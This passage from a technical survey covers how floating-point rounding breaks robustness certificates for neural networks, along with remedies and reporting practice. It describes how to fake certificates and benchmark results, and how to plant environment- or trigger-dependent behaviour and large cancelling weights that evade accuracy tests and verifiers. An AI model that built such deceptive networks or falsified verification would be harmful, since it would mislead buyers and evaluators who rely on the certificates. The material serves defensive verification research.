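Jin and colleagues also report success rates of up to 21% against randomized smoothing. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, could not reproduce this result and suspect that chance played a part. The attack tried up to 1,000 candidates per image and counted a prediction as changed whenever a different class won the vote, even without a statistically clear lead, so some candidates would win by luck. The reported rates fit this explanation, since at the highest noise level they fell from 21% with 100 noisy copies to 4.8% with 10,000, and adding copies reduces the role of luck but not rounding error. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rates relate to the error rate that smoothing allows.

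### Why a small safety margin is not a proof

One defense against errors in the thirteenth decimal place is to subtract a little from every radius, or to verify at 0.1 and claim only 0.09999. This would have stopped many of the attacks above, but it proves robustness only if someone has shown that the rounding error is always smaller than the amount subtracted. That error depends on the number of operations and the size of the numbers.

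A linear classifier with two inputs shows how large the error can get. Let the score be x₁ + x₂ − 2²⁴ and the input be (2²⁴, 3). The true score is 3, and the length of the weight vector is √2, so the true radius is 3/√2, or 2.12. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 3 is halfway between two adjacent representable numbers and rounds up to 2²⁴ + 4, so the computed score is 4 and the computed radius is 2.83.

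Subtracting 0.1 from the claimed radius leaves 2.73, but the input (2²⁴ − 2, 1.25) is only 2.66 away and has a true score of −0.75. Its computed score is also negative, so the network's prediction changes inside the reduced ball. The error can be much larger than this, since multiplying the inputs and the offset by 1,024 makes the radius too large by about 724.

Jin and colleagues likewise constructed linear classifiers that they could attack even after subtracting 0.1 from the radius. In one calculation with inputs in the billions, the error in the radius reached about 1,000. Image classifiers normally use small, scaled inputs, but Zombori and colleagues showed that large numbers can also arise inside a network. An attacker who supplies the network can put them there. Jia and Rinard reject the fixed margin for the same reason.

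A sound margin for rounding error has to be derived from the calculation itself. Jin and colleagues computed guaranteed lower and upper limits at every step and reported the final lower limit as the radius. Their attack's success rate on random linear classifiers then fell to zero in both tests.

### How noise can reveal its starting point

Voráček and Hein constructed false certificates for randomized smoothing that are wrong by much more than the last few decimal places. The smoothing proof relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby inputs, but in floating-point arithmetic it can be possible to tell from a noisy number which value the noise was added to.

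Voráček and Hein illustrate this with a toy 8-bit format, in which numbers between 4 and 8 are 0.25 apart and numbers between 2 and 4 are 0.125 apart. If the original value is 6.5, adding noise of −4.5 gives 2, and adding −4.25 gives 2.25. The format has no number between −4.5 and −4.25, so no noise can turn 6.5 into 2.125. Adding noise of 2.125 to 0 does give 2.125. A program that receives 2.125 can therefore rule out 6.5 as the original value.

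A short calculation can test whether a noisy number started as a suspected value a. It subtracts a from the number, adds a back, and compares the result with the noisy number. The two would always be equal in exact arithmetic, but in floating-point arithmetic they are nearly always equal if the number started as a and often differ if it did not.

Voráček and Hein used this check as a classifier with a single input, giving class 1 when the two numbers matched. With a = 210/255, σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, essentially every copy of a got class 1. The certifier gave a radius of 1.26 with a simple confidence bound, and the standard bound would have given 1.9. But only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 got class 1, so the smoothed classifier predicts the other class there. Since 0 is only 0.82 away from a, well within the 1.26 radius, the certificate is false. More noisy copies would not help,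 because the sampled vote at a is correct and the radius derived from it using the proof is wrong.

The effect is stronger for images because every noisy value can show which image it came from. Voráček and Hein describe pairs of CIFAR-10 images that differ by at most two levels per value. At half or more of the 3,072 positions, the chance that a noisy value could have come from both images is at most 99%. For a whole noisy image, that chance is at most 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about 2 in 10 million. Among 100,000 noisy copies of one image, probably none could also have come from the other, so the vote on the first image gives almost no information about the second.

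Voráček and Hein used rounding error to fake a benchmark result. They grouped the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two and built a classifier that stores 1,000 test images and checks whether a noisy input started as one of them. Standard smoothing gave it 100% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 3, although every test image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A company that knew the test set could combine this classifier with an ordinary network that handles all other inputs. They compare this to the diesel scandal, in which cars detected emissions tests and behaved differently during them.

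Their repair relies on image files storing whole numbers. The classifier first rounds every noisy value to a whole pixel level. The smoothing proof holds for any base classifier, including one that starts with this rounding step. The certifier therefore doesn't need to add floating-point noise. Instead, it calculates the probability of each whole-number change in advance, draws the changes using random integers, and adds them to the pixels. This addition is exact, so it introduces no rounding error. The method also avoids errors in standard Gaussian noise software, and assumes only a source of fair random bits.

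The repair reduces the certified radius in the one-input example to 0.6, which is less than the 0.82 distance to the input with the other prediction. For ordinary networks, certified accuracy with the repair differed from that of standard smoothing by at most 0.4 percentage points at any radius tested in the main comparison, which used 500 CIFAR-10 images. Voráček and Hein found no sign that normally trained networks had benefited from the flaw, but they stress that this does not prove the old certificates correct. The computing time per image stays almost the same if the certifier reuses the same noise for every image.

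*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) cites Voráček and Hein's result and states that it does not claim its own smoothing certificates are sound against an attacker who exploits rounding error.

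## How serious is rounding for deployed networks, and what does a remedy cost?

Rounding is a minor problem for someone who trains a network honestly and runs it in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, but a serious one for someone who has to trust a network that another party built. Some fast certifiers account for rounding, but they lose some certificates in 32-bit arithmetic, and the two that Toby Murray tested in 16-bit arithmetic certified nothing.

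### Theoretical and practical soundness

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output the network would give in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain the output the deployed network computes. The paper proves that interval analysis and its variants, the usual ways to achieve theoretical soundness, do not guarantee practical soundness.

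Suppose a neuron adds 2²⁴, −2²⁴ and 1. An interval verifier that cancels the two large numbers first computes lower and upper bounds of 1, which match the exact sum. But a deployed network that first adds 1 to 2²⁴ in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds the result back to 2²⁴ and ends up with 0, which is outside the verifier's bounds.

Developers rarely control the order of addition. Software splits long sums among the parallel units of a processor, so the order can change with the hardware, the library and the batch size (the number of inputs the network processes at once). According to *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking computations run on someone else's machine, scheduling can also change the result. A verifier can't look these details up because ONNX, a common file format for exchanging networks, doesn't record enough of them (Manino, Farias and colleagues, *Floating-Point Neural Network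 Verification at the Software Level*, 2025).

They also show that SoftSign, an activation function that computes x/(|x| + 1), can decrease as x increases in 32-bit arithmetic, though it never does in exact arithmetic. It gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286, because the denominator rounds up.

Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness takes much more computation than theoretical soundness. There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers two at a time, and a network layer may add thousands. A verifier can't try every order, so it needs bounds that hold for all of them, and such bounds are looser.

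### Networks that change with their environment

To test existing verifiers, Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the order or precision of the arithmetic. Precision can switch a network's behaviour, as order did for Zombori and colleagues, because 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, computed from left to right, is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

Szász and colleagues tried these networks on several well-known verification methods. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable, so none of them is practically sound.

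If the hidden behaviour made a network wrong on nearly every input, an ordinary accuracy test would expose it, but only if the test was run in the environment where the network will be used. Replacing a graphics card, updating a library or changing the batch size after the test could turn the behaviour on. A more careful attacker could also make it depend on a secret trigger in the input, like the backdoor in the previous section, and an accuracy test would probably miss that even in the right environment.

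### How honest networks fare

All of these networks were built to deceive. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) asked how much rounding matters for normally trained networks. Murray used Tobler and colleagues' machine-checked certifier and their three networks, for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The certifier computes with exact fractions, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network.

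The certifier also underestimates robustness because it uses one Lipschitz constant for the whole input space, but this underestimate is not always large enough to offset the rounding error. Murray searched for inputs extremely close to a decision boundary and found false certificates for all three networks, stopping at 30 for each network and number format. The table gives the radii of these certificates.

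| Arithmetic | L2 radius of the false certificates |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.0004 to 0.009 |
| 32-bit | 0.00000004 to 0.000002 |
| 64-bit | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The standard radii for these networks are between 0.141 and 0.3. The smallest change an image file can record is one level, which is 1/255, or about 0.004. The 32-bit violations are about 2,000 times smaller than that, but some of the 16-bit violations are larger than one level.

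Murray then tested whether rounding makes any certificate for a real test image false at the standard radius. A gradient attack searched the ball around each of the roughly 22,500 certified test images for another valid image file that the 32-bit network would classify differently, and found none.

Rounding can make such a certificate false only if the error exceeds both the image's spare margin and the slack in the certifier's bound. In these networks, the error is far too small for that on most images. The failed search suggests, but doesn't prove, that rounding poses little risk to honestly trained 32-bit networks at useful radii. The bugs and faulty proofs described earlier are a bigger risk.

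### When someone else chooses the weights

The result changes if an attacker can alter the network. Murray added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and adjusted the output layer to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and the Lipschitz constants stay the same because they depend on the weights, not on added constants.

In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart. Adding a million to a neuron whose value should be 0.3 therefore gives 1,000,000.3125, and multiplying and adding such large numbers in the output layer introduces further errors. Subtracting the million later does not remove these errors. The difference between the computed and exact outputs grew by a factor of about a million.

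The network looked normal by the usual measures. Its accuracy was 98.33%, down from 98.40%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, the attack now found an image within that radius that the network classified differently. Murray did the same to the other two networks, with constants of three and four million.

| Network | Radius | False certificates found | Share of all certificates |
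|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

The other two networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. The search can miss false certificates, so the true numbers may be higher. Unlike the violations at tiny radii, these false certificates occur on ordinary test images at the radii that papers report, and both images in each pair are valid image files.

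A buyer who inspected the weights would probably notice constants of a million. But Zombori and colleagues showed with their backdoor that an attacker can spread a large number over many layers so that no single weight looks odd. A certifier that accounts for rounding is therefore much more important for someone who buys or downloads a network than for the person who trained it.

### Rounding every bound outwards

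The simplest remedy is rounded interval arithmetic, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Jin and colleagues used it to stop their own attack.

Rounding outwards makes the certifier's own arithmetic safe, but it does not cover rounding in the network. In the example of 2²⁴, −2²⁴ and 1, no rounding occurs when the verifier cancels the large numbers first, so rounding outwards does not change its result.

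*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) presents GPUPoly, a verifier designed to cover both. It belongs to ERAN, a public collection of verifiers, and computes linear relaxations on a graphics card. It rounds outwards and also widens each term of a sum to the neighbouring floating-point numbers before adding. In the example, 2²⁴ becomes the range from 2²⁴ − 1 to 2²⁴ + 2, and −2²⁴ gets a matching range. The sum then lies between about −2 and 4, which includes the 0 that the deployed network computes. Müller and colleagues state that the bounds hold for every rounding mode and every order of operations.

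Protecting against rounding errors doubles the memory GPUPoly needs and more than doubles the operations. It also rules out standard matrix multiplication libraries, so the developers had to write their own. Even so, GPUPoly verified a 34-layer network with about a million neurons in roughly 35 milliseconds. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network at an L∞ radius of 8/255, it took a median of 0.73 milliseconds per image and proved 2,650 of 4,599 correctly classified images robust. A competing verifier with no protection against rounding took a median of 0.32 milliseconds and proved 1,654 robust. GPUPoly proved more because its linear bounds are tighter, not because of how it treats rounding.

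The widening has to match the arithmetic of the deployed network. Near 2²⁴, neighbouring 64-bit numbers are about 0.000000004 apart, so widening by 64-bit steps gives a range that is almost exactly 1 and excludes the 32-bit result of 0. Murray found that ERAN always passes 64-bit numbers to GPUPoly, so the resulting certificates apply to a network that runs in 64-bit arithmetic, but PyTorch and TensorFlow, the main libraries for neural networks, use 32-bit by default.

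Murray modified ERAN to produce 32-bit certificates and tested it on five networks. Two were new networks for EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits, with 62 classes in one version and 47 in the other. Murray also built a lenient variant of GPUPoly that keeps the analysis in 64-bit and accounts for 32-bit rounding only in multiplications. This variant is not sound for a 32-bit network, but it gives a generous estimate of what GPUPoly's approach could achieve. The table gives certified accuracy.

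| Network | GPUPoly, 64-bit network | GPUPoly, 32-bit network | Lenient 32-bit variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09% | 90.46% | 96.73% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 49.43% | 0.02% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26% | 0.02% | 3.00% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46% | 0.00% | 52.13% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54% | 0.00% | 0.69% |

GPUPoly adds an allowance for rounding at every multiplication, and the allowances grow as the analysis passes through the layers. They are negligible in 64-bit arithmetic, where Murray found that they eliminated no certificates, but in 32-bit arithmetic they use up most of the margin on four of the five networks.

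### A separate allowance for rounding

Murray built a certifier that keeps the rounding error in a single term. A larger Lipschitz constant can't absorb this error, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the Lipschitz constant L of the exact network and bounds the rounding separately. The certifier accepts an input x at radius ε if, for every rival class,

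computed margin at x − Lε − (E_x + E_ball) > 0.

Here, E_x bounds how far rounding can move the margin at x, and E_ball does the same for every other input in the ball. The exact margin at x is at least the computed one minus E_x. Moving to another input in the ball lowers the exact margin by at most Lε, and rounding there can put the computed margin at most E_ball below the exact one. If the computed margin at x is greater than E_x + Lε + E_ball, the deployed network gives the same class at both inputs.

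To find these limits, the certifier bounds the error of each layer in turn. When a layer adds n products, the rounding error is at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × the sum of the products' absolute sizes,

apart from a negligible term for extremely small numbers. The constant u is the largest relative error of one rounding, or 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, the factor is about 0.00018. The formula holds for any order of addition, so it covers one of the main ways in which deployment environments differ. Each layer can also stretch the errors it receives from the layer before, and the certifier adds this to the layer's own error.

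These worst-case limits are much larger than the errors that usually occur. A more precise version of the certifier also runs the network on the same input in 64-bit arithmetic. It measures the difference between the 32-bit and 64-bit results, and the actual size of the numbers inside the network. The proof remains valid because the certifier adds a limit on the tiny 64-bit error. Murray intends this version for testing a network before deployment.

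The table compares certified accuracy under the two versions with certified accuracy when rounding is ignored. It covers the five image networks and one for HIGGS, a particle physics dataset. The times are for one input on a laptop processor.

| Network and L2 radius | Rounding ignored | Worst-case limits | With 64-bit measurements | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 2 to 5 ms |
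| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 4 to 9 ms |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 6 to 14 ms |
| HIGGS, 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% | 4 to 14 ms |
| EMNIST, 62 classes, 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% | 4 to 8 ms |
| EMNIST, 47 classes, 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% | 8 to 16 ms |

The certifier also has to compute Lipschitz constants once for each network. This took 19.5 seconds for CIFAR-10 and about three minutes for HIGGS. Using exact fractions for CIFAR-10 takes many hours.

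If the certifier uses the 64-bit measurements, accounting for rounding reduces the share of inputs certified by less than half a percentage point on three of the six networks, about one point on two others, and 8.4 points on CIFAR-10. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in the calculation, while the allowance for an attack grows with the radius ε. CIFAR-10 loses more than the 62-class EMNIST network, which has the same hidden layers, because the certifier's starting limit on the input's size is 207 times the radius for CIFAR-10 and only 35 times for EMNIST. Wider layers also increase the loss. When Murray widened the HIGGS network's layers from 128 to 1,024 neurons, the loss under the worst-case limits rose from 0.4 to 5.9 points, though using the measurements recovered about four-fifths of that.

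Nearly all of the lost CIFAR-10 certificates are probably true. Murray's attack refuted none of them, so their loss reflects the difficulty of proving a limit on the rounding error and is not a sign that the network is fragile. The remaining certificates are stronger evidence than the failed attack. On MNIST, 9,565 of the 9,574 images certified in exact arithmetic now have a proof that accounts for rounding.

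The certifier also gives buyers the protection they lacked, because a supplier who plants large cancelling numbers in a network ends up with no certificates for it. The certifier rejected every false certificate from Murray's searches, and it certified nothing at the standard radii on the three networks with the added constants.

Murray's method kept far more of its certificates in 32-bit arithmetic than GPUPoly did and was over ten times as fast, even though GPUPoly ran on a data-centre graphics card. All five networks had been trained for Lipschitz certificates, which favours Murray's method, but GPUPoly had the easier task of certifying only an L∞ ball that fits inside the L2 ball.

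Murray's proof covers only fully connected networks with simple activations such as ReLU. The theory has been machine-checked, but the program that applies it has not. The proof also assumes standard rounding, but TensorFlow replaces extremely small 32-bit and 64-bit numbers with zero. Murray derives slightly larger bounds for that case. He leaves operations that merge several steps, and hardware with special arithmetic, to future work, so Szász and colleagues' warning still applies to those.

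### Avoiding the problem

Running the network in 64-bit arithmetic is the easiest way to avoid losing certificates, and neither certifier lost any in Murray's tests. However, each number takes twice the memory, and computation is slower on most graphics cards. The certifier still has to account for rounding, as Murray's 64-bit counterexamples show, but doing so doesn't reduce certified accuracy.

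Another option is to run operations in a fixed order, so that the network gives identical results everywhere. *TAO* cites software that does this, and notes that it slows computation and takes engineering work. The certificate then has to cover only one environment, but it no longer applies if that environment changes.

A network can also run in fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, such as 1/256. Adding whole numbers is exact, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result as long as no sum exceeds the largest number the format can hold. But converting a network to this format changes it. For example, a weight of 0.3 becomes 77/256, or about 0.3008, so a certificate for the original network does not carry over. Someone has to certify the converted network or prove a limit on how much the conversion changes its output. Murray points out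 that methods for comparing a network with its converted version have assumed exact arithmetic for both.

In principle, the most direct approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including every rounding step. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose tools for checking software on 912 small problems involving neural network code, whose correct answers were known. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no verdict on the rest, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. The largest network in the test had 170,000 parameters, compared with two billion in the largest LipNeXt network.

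### Low-precision formats

The largest certified networks use much coarser arithmetic than any of these remedies can handle. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with the same range as 32-bit numbers but only 8 significant binary digits, or between two and three decimal digits. When they trained an earlier design, LiResNet, in bfloat16 on ImageNet, it sometimes produced numbers too large to store, so they had to use 32-bit arithmetic for it.

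Low precision can affect a LipNeXt certificate, which assumes that the network's Lipschitz constant is 1. This requires the weight matrices to be exactly orthogonal. The training method uses a fast approximation that lets them drift slightly, then corrects them after each pass through the training data. Storing the corrected matrices in a 16-bit format would introduce new errors. Each of the network's 32 blocks multiplies by three such matrices. If each matrix stretched some inputs by 0.1%, the limit on the Lipschitz constant would be 1.001⁹⁶, or about 1.10, and the true guaranteed radius would be about 9% smaller than the stated one.

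The scores are the other weak point if the network also runs in bfloat16. A certificate at radius 36/255 needs a margin of 0.141 × √2, or about 0.2. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so the final rounding alone could change the difference between two scores near 10 by up to 0.0625, almost a third of the margin.

Murray's method can't determine how large the errors are. It doesn't work for any layer where the number of inputs times u is 1 or more, because its error bounds become useless there. In bfloat16, u is 1/256, so the method excludes any layer with 256 or more inputs, and LipNeXt's layers have at least 1,024. This restriction is too pessimistic for hardware that multiplies 16-bit numbers but adds the products in 32-bit arithmetic, a case Murray leaves for future work.

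Hu and colleagues do not bound rounding error, so their certificates are proofs about a network that runs in exact arithmetic. Training in bfloat16 does not invalidate these proofs, because a certificate depends only on the final weights. The 32-bit and 64-bit formats can represent every bfloat16 number exactly, so someone could convert the weights without changing them, compute an upper bound on each matrix's norm in 64-bit arithmetic, and then run the network in the wider format. This would avoid most of the rounding but lose much of bfloat16's advantage in speed and memory.

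## How are certified results presented, and how could they be reported accurately?

Papers on certification usually define their guarantee precisely in the main text, but their abstracts and introductions often leave out the norm or mention uses that the proofs do not cover. It is less clear whether this misleads readers, because most of the evidence on how people read mathematical guarantees comes from research on differential privacy.

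### Broad introductions, narrow proofs

In the LipNeXt paper, Hu and colleagues give autonomous driving, medical image processing and malware classification as reasons to want formal guarantees. Their experiments certify robustness to changes of L2 size 1 or less in photographs from four standard collections. For driving, they cite work whose title refers to "semantic attacks" on systems with several sensors. A small L2 ball is a poor match for malware and for semantic attacks, which make meaningful changes such as rotating an object.

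This doesn't make the paper's claims false. Hu and colleagues use these examples to explain why robustness matters, not to suggest that LipNeXt is ready for use in a car. They also state in the main text that they consider only L2. Brau and colleagues also open with autonomous vehicles and radiology, but two papers are too few to show how common this practice is.

The main ImageNet claim in the LipNeXt abstract is an improvement of "up to +8% at ε=1" over earlier Lipschitz networks. The abstract doesn't give the norm or the pixel scale. The 8% means percentage points, since certified accuracy rose from 14.2% for LiResNet to 22.4% for LipNeXt. LiResNet had 51 million parameters, about a fortieth as many as LipNeXt. At the smaller radius of 36/255, the main text gives a lead of 3%, but the size of the lead depends on the training data. LipNeXt is 3.6 points ahead of BRONet if neither uses generated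 images, but only 0.5 points ahead if BRONet uses them.

Individual phrases can also go further than the proof. The table includes examples from both defenders and critics of certification.

| Source | Wording | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | The model's outputs "remain unchanged" within the ball | The predicted class stays the same, but the scores can change |
| Hu and colleagues | In security-critical uses, guarantees "must be absolute" | Their own guarantee holds in exact arithmetic, which no deployed network uses |
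| Mangal and colleagues | An input that passes the check "is not an adversarial example" | No change of size ε or less altered the prediction, but a larger one may have |
| Cullen and colleagues | A certificate "measures the distance" to the nearest input with another class | The distance is at least the certified radius, and may be much larger |
| Brau and colleagues | A network with a known Lipschitz constant is "certifiable by-design" | The network can supply a radius for its predictions, but it may be close to zero |

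Mangal and colleagues limit the attacker to changes of size ε, but this limit appears in the surrounding text and the proof, not in the theorem. Anyone who quotes the theorem alone makes a claim that spoofed certificates disprove.

The term "certified defence" is also ambiguous. Mangal and colleagues note that it can mean certifying a test set, checking each input while the network is in use, or certified training. Many certified training methods rely on rules of thumb that only make a later proof easier, so a network trained this way has no certificates until someone runs a certifier on it.

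### Wording that matches the proof

Brau and colleagues show that a paper can state these limits briefly. They write that a certificate shows that a prediction is "stable, not that it is correct", and they call certified accuracy a lower bound. In a table comparing defences, they put the tick for randomized smoothing in brackets because its certificates are only probabilistic. They also mention the difference between exact and floating-point arithmetic.

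Readers probably most want a claim about new inputs under attack, and Mangal and colleagues state one precisely. If an attacker can change every input by up to ε, the network's expected accuracy on the changed inputs is at least its certified accuracy on unchanged inputs from the same source. This assumes that the true label never changes within ε of a natural input, and that inputs with different labels are at least 2ε apart.

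No attacker limited to L2 changes of size 1 can reduce the largest LipNeXt network's expected accuracy on new ImageNet-like photographs below about 22.4%, even if nobody runs the certifier on them. This claim is stronger and more useful than "the network is 22.4% robust", and it includes the conditions under which it applies.

### Does the wording create "security theatre"?

Security theatre means measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. Cullen and colleagues argue that certification risks becoming this, in four steps.

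1. The wording promises a lot. Terms such as "certified guarantee" and "certified defence" imply an absolute improvement in security. Some of the phrases above support this, although the papers' formal definitions are narrower.
2. Certificates deliver less than that, because they cover only one threat model and don't show that a prediction is right or an input untouched. The evidence for this is strong.
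3. People who believe the broad promise may neglect other protections. Someone confident that a model is certifiably robust may see no need for further security measures. Cullen and colleagues give no example of this happening.
4. Attackers can exploit the misplaced confidence, for example by spoofing a certificate. Researchers have done this on test networks.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that certificates "may provide more security theater than actual security". The weakest part of their argument concerns how people behave. Mangal and colleagues note that certified defences are not widely used, and Cullen and colleagues themselves call the technology immature. Few operators can therefore have been misled so far, and the argument is mainly a warning about future use.

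Cullen and colleagues consider the objection that a certificate improves security even if the protection is incomplete. They accept this, but reply that false confidence could divert attention from other defences and make developers complacent.

Which effect is larger depends on the attacks a system faces. Suppose 5 of every 100 attacks on a system use small pixel changes, and certification stops them all. If the operator then drops a check that used to stop 10 of the other 95, the system is less secure than before. Because documented attackers rarely restrict themselves to small Lp changes, a little complacency could cancel the benefit. But if the operator keeps every other protection, certification is a net gain unless it lowers the network's ordinary accuracy too much.

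The other objection is that the research is for specialists, so clearer explanations can wait until the methods reach a wider public. Cullen and colleagues reply that specialists need to know the limits too, and that managers and customers may overestimate an unexplained certificate. The objection is reasonable for a detail that specialists can find in the main text, such as LipNeXt's norm. It doesn't apply when a paper omits the detail, and experts can misread guarantees too, as they have with differential privacy.

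### How people read mathematical guarantees

Cullen and colleagues call for research on how the presentation of certificates affects users' expectations, but they report no such study. The nearest evidence concerns differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee for statistics about people. An organisation adds random noise to a calculation so that one person's data can have only a limited effect on the result. Formally, if M is the noisy calculation, D and D′ are datasets that differ in one person's data, and S is any set of possible results, then

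P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

In differential privacy, ε is a privacy parameter, not a radius, and a smaller value means stronger privacy. The small number δ allows for rare exceptions. As with a robustness certificate, the proof can be valid while its parameters mean little to most readers. Researchers have also used mathematics shared by the two fields to derive smoothing certificates.

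Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, the media and academic work, and condensed them into six typical ones. They surveyed 1,208 people in the United States, asking each to imagine being asked to share either their salary or their medical records. Some read one of the six descriptions, while a control group read nothing about privacy protection. Everyone then judged whether their data could leak in each of six ways, such as to a hacker or through a court order.

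The right answers depend on whether the differential privacy is local or central, which most real descriptions left out. In the local form, each person's device adds noise before sending the data, so the organisation never holds the original values. In the central form, the organisation holds the original data and adds noise only to the statistics it publishes, so a hacker who breaks in can typically read everything.

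Describing differential privacy as "the gold standard in data privacy and protection" nearly doubled the odds that people expected protection from hackers, compared with the control group. Telling people that they "incur almost no risk" multiplied those odds by 2.6 and raised expectations of protection against five of the six kinds of leak. Four of those five expectations are false for a typical central system.

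A description based on the mathematical definition also led more people to expect that a data analyst or another organisation could not learn their data, which is false for a typical central system. That description also stated that joining the database carries no risk, so the mathematical language may not have caused the error. Across all the leaks, people's expectations were right about half the time for the central form and less than half the time for the local form.

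These results are better evidence that broad wording raises expectations than that it changes behaviour. People who read a description were no more willing to share their data than the control group. According to Cummings and colleagues, an earlier study, *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (2020), did find greater willingness. It used longer descriptions and excluded people who still misunderstood them after a second reading. Neither study tested engineers deciding whether to deploy a classifier, so the parallel with robustness certificates is only suggestive.

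Experts can also misread a guarantee. *We Need a Standard* (Dibia, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a data release with a confusing statement of its unit of privacy. This unit is what the guarantee counts as one person's contribution. Specialists concluded that the guarantee was weaker than its authors claimed, and the authors had to clarify it. The choice of unit can greatly affect how strong a guarantee is. If δ is zero and ε is 0.5 for each day of a person's data, the guarantee for 30 days is only ε = 15, and the factor e^ε rises from 1.6 to about 3.3 million.

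Dibia and colleagues interviewed 12 experts about what a standard privacy label should contain. The experts largely agreed that it should give ε, δ and the unit of privacy, but agreed less on which values are normal for some parameters. The researchers also asked about a layered label, with a short statement for most readers and the technical details underneath. This format would suit robustness certificates.

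### What standards and the law ask for

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) is an international standard on how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving that neural networks are robust. The British edition, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023* (2024), has the same scope. That scope includes no required radius or minimum certified accuracy, so a buyer who knows only that a company followed the standard could not tell how robust its network is.

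The US standards institute NIST has published a guide to terminology, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which classifies attacks on AI systems and the defences against them. It is meant to provide a common language for other standards and for practical security guidance. SecurityWeek reports that NIST has also warned developers and users that there is no foolproof way to protect such systems.

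The EU AI Act imposes legal duties on providers of high-risk systems. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and lists adversarial examples among the attacks that technical measures must address where appropriate. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness that the provider has tested, along with known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Neither article requires certificates or specifies a norm or radius. A provider could use certified accuracy to describe the tested level, but would then arguably have to list likely attacks outside the certified ball among those circumstances.

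Cullen and colleagues point out that general security frameworks, such as ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, treat risk as something to monitor continuously. They add that a small organisation might satisfy an audit just by recording its certificates. Such a record is of little use unless it also shows what the certificates cover.

### A full statement of one result

The LipNeXt abstract's "+8% at ε=1" can be expanded into a statement that someone outside the field could check. The table assumes the usual ImageNet test set of 50,000 images, each 224 × 224 pixels.

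| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Network | LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters, in the version trained for this radius |
| Data | ImageNet, 1,000 classes; sampling error of about 0.4 points |
| Norm, radius and units | L2, radius 1, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 |
| Size in practice | Enough to change every pixel value by 0.66 of a level out of 255 |
| Clean accuracy | 41.0% |
| Certified accuracy | 22.4% |
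| Correct but not certified | 18.6%, with no attack results to show how many are vulnerable |
| Certifier | Lipschitz bound, computed from the network's scores in one ordinary run |
| Confidence level | No sampling, so no permitted error rate |
| Arithmetic | Exact; the network was trained in bfloat16, and the proof includes no allowance for rounding |
| Earlier results | LiResNet, 14.2%; randomized smoothing, about 44%, with a 0.1% chance of error per image |
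| Not covered | Larger L2 changes, most rotations and shifts, visible patches, replaced images, and tampering with the training data or weights |
| Use on new images | Each image needs its own check, which does not show that the prediction is right or the image untouched |

An abstract has no room for all this, but the essentials fit into fewer than 60 words:

> On ImageNet, a LipNeXt network with 2 billion parameters classifies 41.0% of test images correctly. For 22.4% of test images, the prediction is correct and, in exact arithmetic, provably stays the same under every L2 change of size up to 1 (pixels scaled from 0 to 1). LiResNet, an earlier network with 51 million parameters, reached 14.2% on this second measure.

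The statement needs extra entries for other certifiers. For randomized smoothing, it should give the noise level, the number of noisy copies, the permitted error rate, and how many test images the researchers used and how they chose them. It should also say whether the deployed system takes the same vote. For a complete verifier, it should give the time limit and the number of images left undecided. Cullen and colleagues also want papers to report computing time, memory and how far the work can run in parallel, so that users can judge whether a method suits them.

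Researchers should also publish the weights, the certifier's code and the radius for each image. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a single counterexample inside the certified radius disproves a certified claim, whereas an empirical accuracy figure allows for some failures. Outsiders can look for that counterexample only if they have the network and know which images are certified. Smoothing certificates have a stated error rate, so only a rate of false certificates well above it would disprove the overall claim.
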